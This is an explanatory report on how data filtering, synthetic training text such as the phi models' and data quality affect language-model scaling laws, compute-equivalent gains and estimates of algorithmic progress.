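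Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, argued that selection could in principle do much better than either. With ordinary scaling, cutting error from 3% to 2% might take ten times as much data, because most new examples repeat what the model already knows. They studied the simplest case they could solve mathematically, a perceptron, which learns to separate two classes of points with a single flat boundary. With randomly chosen points, the error is inversely proportional to the number of points. As the estimate of the boundary improves, fewer random points land in the region still in doubt.

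Now suppose someone ranks the points by difficulty and keeps only the hardest ones, which lie close to the boundary. Each of them carries a roughly constant amount of new information, and the error can fall exponentially with the number of points kept. The theory attaches three conditions:

- The starting pool has to be large. With little data, keeping hard examples makes the model worse, and it is better to keep easy ones.
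- The share of examples kept has to shrink as the pool grows. With a fixed share, the error falls quickly at first and then returns to the ordinary slope.
- The ranking has to be very accurate. If the boundary used for ranking is 10 degrees off the true one, there comes a point where keeping less than 24% of the data no longer helps. At 20 degrees off, the limit is 46%.

Sorscher and colleagues also found better-than-power-law scaling in image classifiers, over the range they could test. On ImageNet, though, most of the ranking methods they tried did poorly, and the best could discard only about 20% of the images without hurting performance. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) disputes that such methods can change the slope of the scaling curve, because performance drops sharply once they keep 30% of the data or less.

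Language-model filters keep far less than 30% of their data and still help, but web crawls contain a lot of junk to remove, whereas ImageNet is already curated and its main waste is redundancy. So far, these filters seem mostly to shift the scaling curve without making it steeper. Mizrahi and colleagues found an advantage at every scale they tested and could summarise it as one multiplier over a thousandfold range of compute. None of the language-model studies here found anything like exponential scaling.

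The condition that the selected share shrinks is also hard to meet with web text. To train on ten times as many selected tokens while keeping a smaller share, a developer needs more than ten times as much raw text. The supply of web text is limited, so a developer who relies on it has to keep a larger share as training runs grow.

### The best filter depends on the compute budget

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) found that filtering a fixed pool of data can help at low compute and hurt at higher compute. The study trained models to match images to captions, starting from 128 million image-caption pairs. When the model saw 128 million examples in training, a popular filter that keeps the best tenth of the pairs beat unfiltered data by 7.5 percentage points, averaged over 18 tasks. Past 450 million examples, unfiltered data did better. By then, the model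 trained on filtered data had seen each pair about 35 times.

Their formula gives each slice of the data its own exponent, so here quality does change the slope. Error falls with the number of examples as n^b, with b at −0.18 for the best tenth of the data and −0.10 for the fourth-best tenth. But the exponent shrinks by a constant factor each time the model repeats the data. After four passes, the best tenth was reducing error less than the fourth-best tenth would have on a first pass. The best policy was therefore to keep the top 10% for runs of up to about 100 million examples, the top 20% up to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that.

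An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer keeps the model the same size throughout and has 10 trillion tokens, of which 1 trillion are good. The first time the model reads a token, it is worth 1 if ordinary and 3 if good. Each rereading of a good token is worth two thirds of the previous reading, so successive readings are worth 3, 2, 1.33, 0.89 and so on. A trillion tokens drawn at random from the whole pool are worth 1.2 trillion, because a tenth of them are good.

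| Tokens read | Value of good text only, repeated | Value of unfiltered text | Compute-equivalent gain from filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 3.0 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 2.5 |
| 4 trillion | 7.2 trillion | 4.8 trillion | 1.5 |
| 10 trillion | 8.8 trillion | 12.0 trillion | 0.74 |

The same filter's gain falls from 2.5 to 0.74, dropping below 1 at a little over 7 trillion tokens. The best plan for 10 trillion tokens is to train on the good text three times and use ordinary text for the remaining 7 trillion, which gives a value of 13.3 trillion.

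A fixed multiplier for curation is wrong because it assumes that the supply of good text grows with the size of the run. For example, a forecaster might write effective compute as 4.7 times actual compute because that was the gain in runs of up to 10²² FLOP. The supply did grow with run size in the DataComp-LM benchmark. Li and colleagues found that the ranking of datasets at small scales closely matched the ranking at larger ones, but they gave every size of run a raw pool about 57 times as large as its training set. Even a filter that kept only 2% of the pool left enough text for about one pass.

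Outside a benchmark, developers can't enlarge the pool of text whenever they need more. DCLM-Baseline contains 3.8 trillion tokens. A trillion-parameter model needs 20 trillion at the Chinchilla ratio, so training would have to go through the whole set more than five times. Such a run takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than the 5 × 10²⁶ that a 2026 Stanford paper gives as the best estimate for frontier pretraining.

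### How far the limit applies to language models

Language-model studies disagree about how soon a developer should loosen the filter as compute grows. Mizrahi and colleagues estimated that the best share of data to keep rises from 3% at 10²⁰ FLOP to 30% at 10²³. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Saada and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with quality classifiers and found no clear trend after allowing for noise. They suspect the results differ because Mizrahi's relies on extrapolation. The runs used to fit Mizrahi's curves stopped at 6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

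In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) give a reason not to loosen the filter too early. With suitable changes to the training recipe, up to ten passes over a strictly filtered dataset could beat a single pass over a dataset ten times larger, across compute budgets spanning several orders of magnitude. They also got better results by choosing how many times to repeat each document instead of repeating all of them equally. Careful training can therefore make text lose value more slowly than the third per reading used in the worked example.

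In the Stanford paper *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked which dataset would give the lowest loss if compute were unlimited. They took a random 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text. They then trained models of different sizes on each of the six datasets for as long as training was useful. The unfiltered sample was the worst of the six at low compute, but with enough training it became the best for models with at least 330 million parameters.

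Repetition is part of the explanation, since 2.1% of that sample is only about 14 million tokens. Model size also matters. A model with 15 million parameters seemed unlikely to do better on the raw sample than on the more loosely filtered versions, however long it trained. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can handle bad text in parts of the network that don't interfere with the rest, while a small model has to use the same parts for good and bad text. They prove a version of this for a very simple linear network, where extra tasks in the data do no harm unless the network has too little capacity for all of them, in which case the tasks compete.

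They also added web pages with the words in random order. These pages hurt the smallest model, but in most cases they eventually helped a model with 330 million parameters. If someone shuffles "The capital of France is Paris", a model can still learn that "France" and "Paris" go together. But they expect that enough copies of the false sentence "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would teach a model that Copenhagen is the capital. In a small check of web pages on four exam subjects, pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered pages that contradicted it by at least ten to one.

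Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for the full crawl of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would outperform filtered text only at about 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly 2,000 times their figure for today's frontier. They expect filtering to remain important while compute is scarce. The estimate is shaky because they extrapolate from samples of at most 10 billion tokens and compare against RefinedWeb, which uses rule-based filters, rather than a stronger classifier. They also mainly measure error in predicting text, which can change differently from test scores. They report that earlier work by Saada's team found classifier filtering could raise benchmark scores without improving the prediction of high-quality text.

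A filter thus loses value as compute grows for two separate reasons. The selected text runs out, and the text the filter would remove does less harm to larger models. Mizrahi's team found that the best filter is looser for larger runs even when no text repeats, which suggests that the second effect occurs without the first.

### Scaling laws with a quality term

The standard scaling law has no place for any of this, because it counts every token equally. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add a quality score Q between 0 and 1:

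L = E + A/N^a + B/(D^b Q^γ)

At Q = 1 this is the ordinary law. A lower Q has the same effect as a smaller dataset, and the fitted exponent γ determines how much smaller. The simplest definition of Q is the share of the data that is uncorrupted. A task with two possible labels illustrates the reasoning. If a share η of the labels is flipped at random, the data is worth (1 − 2η)² times as much as clean data. With 10% of the labels flipped, 100 examples are worth only 64 clean ones, because each wrong label also cancels some of the information from the correct ones.

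To test the law, Subramanyam and colleagues added noise at seven levels to translation and text-prediction datasets of three sizes. The loss changed predictably with Q, and moderate corruption did limited damage. This is good evidence about noise, but the formula fits the selection of web text less well. It assumes that cleaning multiplies the effective amount of data by the same factor in small and large runs, unless someone recalculates Q each time the text repeats. Q also does not depend on N, so the formula cannot reproduce Mohri's finding that junk harms small models and can help large ones.

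Newer scaling laws include the size of the data pool. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) fits a formula that predicts the best proportions for mixing a scarce target dataset, such as quality-filtered text or text in a particular language, with plentiful generic text. The formula uses the size of the scarce dataset and the compute budget. In the paper's experiments, larger models got more out of limited data, and training tolerated much more repetition of the scarce data when it was mixed with generic text than when it was used alone. *InfoLaw* (2026) also combines quality-weighted mixtures and repetition in a single scaling law. Forecasters who use these laws need to estimate how much good text exists as well as project compute.

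## What do small models trained on synthetic text show?

Filtering can only select from text people have already written. Developers can also train a model on synthetic data, which is text written by another model. The most striking results come from small models. If a small model trained briefly on synthetic text scores as well as a large model trained on ordinary text, better data seems to have substituted for a lot of compute.

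### From TinyStories to phi-4

In early 2023, language models with about 125 million parameters could rarely write more than a few words of coherent English, even after long training. Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. *TinyStories* (2023) reports that models with fewer than 10 million parameters, trained on these stories, could write several paragraphs of fluent and varied prose with almost perfect grammar. The narrow subject matter probably helped a lot, because a model that only has to write for small children can use its few parameters for grammar and plot.

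Eldan and Li then joined a Microsoft team that tried the approach on code. In *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the team trained phi-1 and tested it mainly on HumanEval, a set of 164 problems that each require writing a short Python function from a description. The table compares phi-1 with other models of the time. The compute figures are rough estimates from C ≈ 6ND, using the model and dataset sizes the team lists.

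| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | 1.3B | 51B (about 8 passes over 7B) | 4 × 10²⁰ | 50.6% |
| Replit | 2.7B | 525B | 9 × 10²¹ | 21.9% |
| StarCoder | 15.5B | 1T | 9 × 10²² | 33.6% |
| WizardCoder | 16B | 1T | 10 × 10²² | 57.3% |
| PaLM-Coder | 540B | 780B | 3 × 10²⁴ | 35.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175B | Not listed | Not listed | 47% |
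| GPT-4 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | 67% |

phi-1 beat StarCoder with less than a two-hundredth of the compute. Its pretraining took under four days on eight graphics chips.

The 7 billion tokens had three parts:

- About 6 billion tokens were code written by people. The team started with more than 35 billion tokens of public Python code and programming questions. It filtered them with a classifier trained on GPT-4's ratings of educational value, much as Penedo's team later did with another model's ratings for FineWeb-Edu.
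- Just under 1 billion tokens were textbooks written by GPT-3.5, which mixed explanations with short pieces of code.
- About 180 million tokens were exercises with solutions, also written by GPT-3.5. There were about 880,000 of them, each a short function to complete.

The hard part was getting varied text, because a model given the same request many times tends to write nearly the same textbook each time. Eldan and Li had dealt with this by putting random words into each request and requiring the story to use them. For phi-1, the team varied the topic and intended reader of the textbooks and the function names in the exercises. GPT-3.5 also made many mistakes, but phi-1 still learned to code well.

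The team's internal comparisons are better evidence than the table, because they changed the data but not the model's size. A 350-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered code stopped improving at 12.2% on HumanEval, even after about 200 billion tokens. On filtered code it reached 17.7% with well under half as many tokens, and adding the synthetic textbooks raised this to 20.1%. The exercises had by far the largest effect, raising the 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 29% to 51% even though they made up less than 3% of the text.

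*Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) extended the method beyond code with phi-1.5, which also has 1.3 billion parameters. On HumanEval, a version trained only on filtered web text scored 17.2%, one trained on synthetic text 34.1%, and one trained on both 41.4%. On GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems, the web-only version solved fewer than 3% and the mixed version 44.6%, by writing code to find the answer.

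By the end of 2024, the series had reached phi-4, with 14 billion parameters. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a much more elaborate way of producing text. The team starts with "seeds", human-written passages from web pages, books and code that it selected for their reasoning content. A model turns each seed into exercises, discussions or worked problems, then criticises its own draft and revises it. For code, the team often takes an existing program and has a model write the task that the program solves. The team runs synthetic code against tests and drops what fails.

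They also selected questions of the right difficulty by having a model answer each one several times. They dropped questions where all the answers agreed, which were too easy, and questions where all the answers differed, which were too hard or badly worded. They kept the rest and used the most common answer as the correct one.

This process produced about 400 billion tokens. phi-4 trained on about 10 trillion tokens, of which 40% were synthetic and another 15% were web pages rewritten by a model. Other web text made up 15%, code 20% (some of it also synthetic), and books, academic papers and similar sources 10%. The mixture required far more synthetic text than there was, so training made almost 14 passes over it. In smaller trials, 12 passes over the synthetic text gave better exam scores than 4 passes plus enough fresh web pages to make up the difference.

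phi-4 outscored GPT-4o, the model that wrote much of its training material, by 56.1 to 50.6 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 80.4 to 74.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Synthetic data can do more than pass on the abilities of the model that generates it, because the text can be filtered and revised before training. phi-4's developers selected good seed texts, used voting to choose answers, ran the code and had models revise their drafts. Each of these steps can make the text better than GPT-4o's usual output.

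### Small models in 2025 and 2026

The next phi models learned from examples of step-by-step reasoning. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes how phi-4 was trained further on solutions written by o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The new 14-billion-parameter model did better than a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and came close to DeepSeek-R1 itself on mathematics, science and coding tests. In 2026 Microsoft released a 15-billion-parameter version that also reads images. According to Techzine's *Microsoft introduces open-source multimodal Phi-4 reasoning model*, the company used GPT-4o and o4-mini to rewrite incorrect captions in the training data.

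So the approach still produces strong models for their size, but the evidence only shows them catching up with larger models. In each of these cases, a more capable or more expensive model already existed and helped to write the data. Newer small models can also displace them. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model*, reports that Microsoft replaced Phi-4-mini in its Edge browser with a smaller model that November.

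By contrast, another Microsoft team, Microsoft AI, pretrained the model in *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) on 30 trillion tokens written by people. It used no text generated by language models at this stage and tried to remove any from its sources. The team says that a model can acquire abilities faster by imitating another model, but that the result is less robust and harder to improve through long reinforcement learning. MAI-Thinking-1 solves 97% of the problems in AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition.

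That result shows that strong reasoning doesn't require synthetic pretraining text. It is weaker evidence about whether synthetic text saves compute, because MAI-Thinking-1 took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain, more than seven times as much as phi-4. The model has a trillion parameters, of which about 35 billion are active for each token. Microsoft AI also warns that the apparent benefit of a new dataset often shrinks as compute grows, so the phi results may not extend to frontier models.

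### Do the scores hold up on new questions?

Soon after phi-1 appeared, the obvious suspicion was that its training data had included test questions, a problem researchers call contamination. This can happen by accident because benchmark questions circulate on the web. Synthetic data adds another route, because a model trained on HumanEval questions may generate similar exercises when a developer asks for short Python problems.

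Gunasekar and colleagues first looked for exercises that shared a sequence of 13 words with a test problem and found four matches, all harmless. They then compared the meaning and structure of the code, a stricter check that catches exercises asking for the same thing in different words. At one setting of this check, 71 of the 164 HumanEval problems closely resembled at least one exercise.

| HumanEval problems | phi-1 | phi-1 retrained without the similar exercises | StarCoder, with a better prompt |
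|---|---|---|---|
| 71 with a similar exercise | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| 93 without one | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| All 164 | 50.6% | 50.6% | 41.5% |

The team emphasises the bottom row, where phi-1 keeps its lead after they remove the similar exercises. It still scored 45.1% when they removed about 40% of all the exercises, which is good evidence that it hadn't simply memorised answers. However, the rows above show that phi-1's overall lead of 15 problems over StarCoder came entirely from problems that resembled its exercises. The two models were about equal on the other 93.

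phi-1's lead over StarCoder also nearly disappeared on 50 unusual problems that a separate group wrote for the study. When GPT-4 graded the answers, phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%, compared with 51% and 34% on HumanEval. So phi-1 was probably not a better programmer than StarCoder, but it was about as good on unfamiliar short problems with less than a two-hundredth of the training compute.

A year later, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) ran an outside test, reported in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They hired people to write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8k, without help from any language model, and called the set GSM1k. A model that had learned arithmetic should do equally well on both sets.

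The comparison only works if the new problems are no harder than the old ones, so the team checked. Given four old problems and one new one, annotators picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. Other annotators solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones in 15 minutes. Two models from before GSM8k's release also each scored about the same on both sets.

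Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. It dropped for almost every size and version of the phi and Mistral models, while frontier models showed little or no drop. Phi-2, the 2023 successor to phi-1.5, fell by 6%, which suggests the benchmark had overstated its ability somewhat. But it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, a model over 25 times its size.

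Zhang and colleagues doubt that leaked questions explain the whole drop. Models that assigned higher probability to the exact GSM8k questions tended to drop more, but the rank correlation was only 0.36, and one of the models with the largest drops showed no sign of having been trained on the questions. Developers can also train towards a test without copying it, by choosing the version of a model that scores best or by collecting data that resembles the test. A synthetic dataset of short exercises with definite answers resembles such a test fairly closely.

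phi-4's developers used a contest that didn't exist when they collected their data. American schools held the AMC 10 and 12 mathematics competitions in November 2024, after the team had made its final training choices. phi-4 scored higher than the other models of its size in the comparison and higher than several much larger ones. That rules out leaked questions. It doesn't rule out training towards the type of question, because AMC problems are short, self-contained and close in style to the MATH benchmark.

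Rewriting web pages carries less risk of direct leakage. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), 0.057% of the roughly 10.5 million documents from the worst combination of prompt and model tested shared a ten-word sequence with a benchmark. But this kind of word matching missed exercises in phi-1's training data that were similar to benchmark problems.

### Strong at exams, weak elsewhere

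phi-1 could write only Python, knew few specialised programming libraries and did much worse when a request contained grammatical mistakes. phi-4 is far more general, but its scores are still uneven. Qwen 2.5, an Alibaba model of the same size, helps to separate the effects of the training recipe from the effects of being small.

| Test | phi-4 (14B) | Qwen 2.5 (14B) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA: graduate-level science | 56.1 | 42.9 | 50.6 |
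| MATH: competition mathematics | 80.4 | 75.6 | 74.6 |
| DROP: reading and reasoning about a passage | 75.5 | 85.5 | 80.9 |
| IFEval: following exact instructions | 63.0 | 78.7 | 84.8 |
| SimpleQA: short factual questions | 3.0 | 5.4 | 39.4 |

SimpleQA scores mostly reflect model size, since both small models do badly. A model also loses marks on SimpleQA if it declines to answer when it isn't sure. Size can't explain phi-4's weaker results in following instructions and reading passages, because Qwen is just as small. Phi-4 beats GPT-4o on two of the thirteen benchmarks that Abdin and colleagues report.

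The same team tested more directly what synthetic text leaves out by training a 13-billion-parameter model only on synthetic data. They compared it with phi-3-medium, the previous model in the series, which had trained on both synthetic and web text. The new model scored 12.1 points higher on HumanEval and 4.9 higher on MATH, but 14.8 lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. When rewritten web pages made up half of the training text, the TriviaQA loss was 7.7 points. Models trained only on synthetic data also made up more facts.

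Synthetic text mostly improves the quality of training data, rather than its quantity or coverage. It presents reasoning clearly and in order, whereas a person's solution may begin with the final answer or skip the difficult step. Coverage comes largely from the seeds, the human-written texts that synthetic text is made from. Abdin and colleagues found that questions written by people were substantially more useful than synthetic ones, and that small errors in a seed could ruin the text made from it.

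The developers argue that a better mixture of training data can fix the gaps. Gunasekar and colleagues considered none of phi-1's limitations fundamental, and some of its skills did extend beyond its exercises. After training on them, it could use graphics libraries that none of the exercises contained, presumably because it had seen those libraries in pretraining. phi-4's developers chose a mixture with more web text than the one that scored best on average, to recover factual knowledge. This is sensible, but it relies on human text to supply what synthetic text lacks.

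### Counting the teacher's compute

The third challenge is that phi-1's training compute excludes the compute used to train GPT-3.5, which generated phi-1's synthetic data. If a small model needs a larger one to learn with so little compute, its results may only show that developers can move compute from one training run to another.

Distillation is the simplest case. In its classic form, a student model learns to match the probabilities a teacher model gives to every possible output. After "The capital of France is", ordinary text supplies one right answer, "Paris". The teacher also supplies its estimates for "Lyon", "beautiful" and thousands of other words, so the student gets more information from each example. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 40% fewer parameters. In an article written jointly with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter,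 Epoch AI puts DistilBERT's training compute at 3% of BERT's.

Training the student, DistilBERT, therefore takes about 33 times less compute than training BERT, not counting the compute used to train and run BERT itself. If a developer trains BERT only to make DistilBERT, the total is 103% of BERT's training compute, plus whatever BERT uses to produce its probabilities, so there is no saving. If the developer makes ten such students, each one's share of the total is 13% of BERT's training compute, and with 100 students it is 4%.

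Synthetic text works in the same way, except that the student sees the teacher's words and not its probabilities. The full cost per student is

Total = S + G + T/M

where S is the compute for training the student, G is the compute for generating its text, T is the compute for training the teacher, and M is the number of students that share the teacher.

Training phi-1 took about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. GPT-3.5 wrote nearly 1.2 billion tokens for it. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on one. If GPT-3.5 had 175 billion parameters, as the phi-1 paper lists, writing the text also took about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training GPT-3.5 itself took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, assuming it required as much compute as GPT-3.

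| Students sharing the teacher | Total per student (FLOP) | Compared with phi-1's own training | Compared with StarCoder's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 790 times | 3.4 times |
| 10 | 3.2 × 10²² | 81 times | 0.35 times |
| 100 | 4.0 × 10²¹ | 10 times | 0.04 times |
| 1,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 2.8 times | 0.01 times |
| Very many | 0.8 × 10²¹ | 2 times | 0.009 times |

GPT-3.5 had many other uses, so it would be unreasonable to count all of its training compute toward phi-1. Models trained on the same synthetic text can also share the compute used to generate it. Phi-1 takes more compute than StarCoder if it is the only such model, but less if there are four or more.

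Generating synthetic data usually takes less compute relative to training when the student model is larger. Epoch AI estimates that generating phi-4's synthetic data took about 25% as much compute as pretraining the model, and describes phi-4 as a relatively extreme case. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that phi-4 was trained on 9.8 trillion tokens over 21 days on 1,920 chips. That comes to roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP, so the synthetic data would add about 2 × 10²³. The EU AI Act counts this added compute as training compute, while the US executive order under Biden did not.

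The right compute total depends on the forecast. S + G is about right for forecasting how soon a small company can match last year's best model, because the teacher already exists. A forecast of when anyone will first reach a new level of ability should also include T, because there may be no stronger teacher to learn from and the developer would have to train one. A low-compute student of a high-compute teacher therefore shows that abilities can spread at low compute, but it is much weaker evidence that a developer can reach them first at low compute.

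The exception would be student models that surpass their teachers, since a developer could then use each model to write better data for the next. phi-4 surpassed its teacher on two reasoning tests, with help from selected human text and checks on the answers. It is still unknown whether this process works over many rounds or in fields where answers are hard to check. Models can also build and check whole tasks for reinforcement learning, which raises related but separate questions.

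### Rewriting web pages

When a teacher model writes new textbooks, it has to supply the facts itself. A less demanding method has a model rewrite existing web pages, so the facts come from the page and the model supplies clearer prose or a different format. A forum argument about why bread fails to rise might become a short encyclopedia article or a series of questions and answers. The rewriting model can be small. Li and colleagues cite WRAP, an early version of the method that worked with models of 1.8 and 7 billion parameters.

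*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of the two methods. The team trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model produced all the synthetic text. It rewrote web pages in a clear, encyclopedic style or as questions and answers, and it wrote new textbooks like those used to train phi. The team then measured how well each trained model predicted ordinary English from a range of sources.

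Models trained only on rewritten web pages did no better than models trained on the raw web. When one third of the text was rewritten and two thirds was raw, models reached the same loss as raw-web models 5 to 10 times faster in the longer runs. Training only on synthetic textbooks was clearly worse than training on the raw web. A billion-parameter model trained on one third textbooks overtook its raw-web equivalent after about 20 billion tokens, but one trained on two thirds textbooks never did.

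This does not necessarily contradict the phi results, because the tests were different. Kang and colleagues left code and mathematics, the subjects in which phi models do best, out of their test texts. A model trained only on textbooks will be bad at predicting court opinions and chat logs, even if it passes more exams.

The 5- to 10-fold gain needs two corrections before a forecaster can use it. The raw web text was unfiltered, and filtering alone brings large gains. The figure also leaves out the compute used for rewriting. A 7-billion-parameter model that processes a page and generates one of the same length uses about 28 billion operations per new token. Training a billion-parameter student takes 6 billion operations per token. If a third of the training tokens are new and each new token is used once, rewriting and training together take about 2.6 times as much compute as training alone,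 and the gain shrinks to 2- to 4-fold. For a student with 100 billion parameters, the same rewriting would add less than 2% to the training compute.

Kang's team found that rewriters larger than about 8 billion parameters didn't necessarily produce better training text, so a larger student model needn't require a larger rewriter. High shares of synthetic text worked less well for larger students, and the advantage of the textbook mixture over raw web text seemed to shrink as students grew. These two findings about student size are only suggestive, because they come from models with no more than 3 billion parameters and from curves that the team extrapolated to 400 billion.

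Researchers are now extending both methods. *BeyondWeb* (2025) covers synthetic data for trillion-scale pretraining. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) finds that organising synthetic textbooks as whole books makes them work better in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final training.

### Model collapse and the right share

If each generation of models learns from text written by the previous one, errors could build up until the output is useless, which researchers call model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that models degrade this way when each generation's text replaces the real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that the problem largely goes away when developers add the synthetic text to the real data instead.

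A simple case shows why this makes such a difference. Suppose someone estimates a population's average height from a sample of real people, with an average squared error of v. In each later generation, the estimate comes only from an equally large sample of simulated people, drawn around the previous estimate, which adds another v. After 100 generations the average squared error is 100v, so a typical error is ten times the original one.

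Now suppose each generation pools its simulated people with all the earlier samples, including the real one. The second sample is half of the pool, so its random error counts for half as much and adds only v/4 to the squared error. The third adds v/9, the fourth v/16, and so on. The total never exceeds about 1.64v. After 100 generations, a typical error is only 28% larger than at the start.

Rare content disappears first when synthetic text replaces the original data. If a word makes up one in 10,000 tokens, a sample of 10,000 tokens has a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained on a sample without the word can't produce it, so the word is also missing from later models' training data. Keeping the original text in the training pool keeps the word available to later models.

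Developers don't plan to throw away their real data, so the second case is closer to current practice. In practice, though, new web pages increasingly contain unlabeled model-written text, so a developer who collects them may have less real data than it thinks. Kang and colleagues tested a single generation and saw no degradation from rewritten pages at foreseeable scales, but mixtures with synthetic textbooks showed patterns that the theory of collapse predicts. This would make sense if rewritten pages keep most of the variety of the originals, while textbooks contain only what the teacher model tends to write.

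For general text prediction, the same study found that the best share of rewritten text is about 30%, though the exact figure depends on model size and the amount of data. It also found that the share matters less for rewritten pages than for textbooks. The share of synthetic text that developers use ranges from none in MAI-Thinking-1's pretraining to more than half for phi-4.

phi-4's developers found that the average score changed little over a wide range of mixtures. They kept a quarter of the text fixed and divided the rest among synthetic text, rewritten pages and filtered web text. Giving all of it to synthetic text raised the average over eight tests by 0.8 points compared with the final mixture, but cost 3.0 points on TriviaQA. Dividing it between synthetic and web text left the average unchanged and gained 6.9 points on TriviaQA. The best share thus depends on whether the developer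 cares more about reasoning or about knowledge.

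## How much of the progress credited to algorithms came from better data?

Better-selected text and synthetic text can both raise a model's scores without more compute. Their contribution to past progress is harder to measure, because researchers usually credit algorithms with any improvement that extra compute doesn't explain, including gains from better data.

### Progress as a remainder

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated the contribution of data separately from those of compute and algorithms. They extended a collection of 124 image classifiers tested on ImageNet and fitted a formula in which accuracy depends on compute, the number of training images and the calendar year, which they used as a proxy for algorithms.

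How an improvement is divided among three inputs depends on the order in which they are added. Extra images may help little when compute is scarce but a lot when it is plentiful, so they get more credit if they are added last. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore used the Shapley value, which averages each input's contribution over all six possible orders.

| Classifiers compared | Algorithms | Compute | Number of images |
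|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet50 | 65% | 35% | None |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e | 30% | 42% | 28% |

Images get no share in the first row because the number of training images didn't change. Across all the comparisons, algorithms account for 25 to 70% of the improvement, compute for 30 to 55%, and images for at most 28%. But the formula measures only the number of images, so a gain from cleaner labels would show up as a gain from algorithms.

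Ho and colleagues used a similar method for language models. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Their estimates, extended over 2014 to 2023, imply a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Forecasters usually quote the result as an efficiency gain of about 3-fold a year. With updated data, the 95% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, which compounds over six years to between 11-fold and about 70-billion-fold.

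The estimate assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given date. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the study's first author, concedes that this is clearly false. He cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

The language-model formula also divides efficiency gains between parameters and data. Between the 2018 transformer and GPT-3, 6.4% of the improvement comes from using data more efficiently and 0.8% from using parameters more efficiently. Data efficiency contributes more in all twelve comparisons the team lists. This would be expected if newer training text were better, but Ho considers it weak evidence because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reverse the result. In the vision study, most of the algorithmic gain came from using compute more efficiently.

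### The case that most of it is data

Ho now thinks "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer. His best guess is that training, including the stages after pretraining, becomes about 10 times more efficient each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model should be about a million times more efficient. Ho doubts that DeepSeek-V3's somewhat different design could account for a gain that large. He thinks most of the improvement comes from better data, and some of the rest from algorithms whose benefits grow with compute.

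He also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a model OpenAI released in 2025. The two took about the same compute to train, but the newer one does much better on MMLU. He uses the way MMLU scores rise with compute in other GPT models to estimate an efficiency gain of 2- to 5-fold a year, or roughly 30- to 3,000-fold over five years. This is good evidence that something besides compute improved, but it doesn't show what, because the models differ in their training text, their design and their later training. Better-selected text also brings large gains on MMLU.

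Ho thinks Beren Millidge makes the best argument for data. In August 2025, Millidge argued that forecasters should divide AI progress into compute, algorithms and data, because much of what they call algorithmic progress is really data progress. He had seen few algorithmic changes with a large effect in the previous three years. He considered the main one to be reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check, which also depends on having the right tasks.

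His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which he says has practically the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. He credits almost all of the difference to data. Llama 2 trained mostly on web pages, while Qwen3 also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. He compares Qwen3 to a child prepared since birth for one exam. Llama 2 probably contains more information from old, obscure forum posts, which benchmarks don't cover.

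As Millidge says, Qwen3's dataset is also bigger. Training a model of the same size on more data takes more compute, so some of the difference is due to compute. He presents the essay as a judgement from experience, without detailed evidence. He says such evidence is scarce because developers never released a model as large as GPT-4 trained on text like GPT-3's, so nobody can see what the better text added.

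One reader replied that progress from data still counts as progress. That's right if a forecaster only extrapolates total progress. But the source matters if progress from data and progress from algorithms could slow at different times. Another reader expected progress to slow once developers run out of data.

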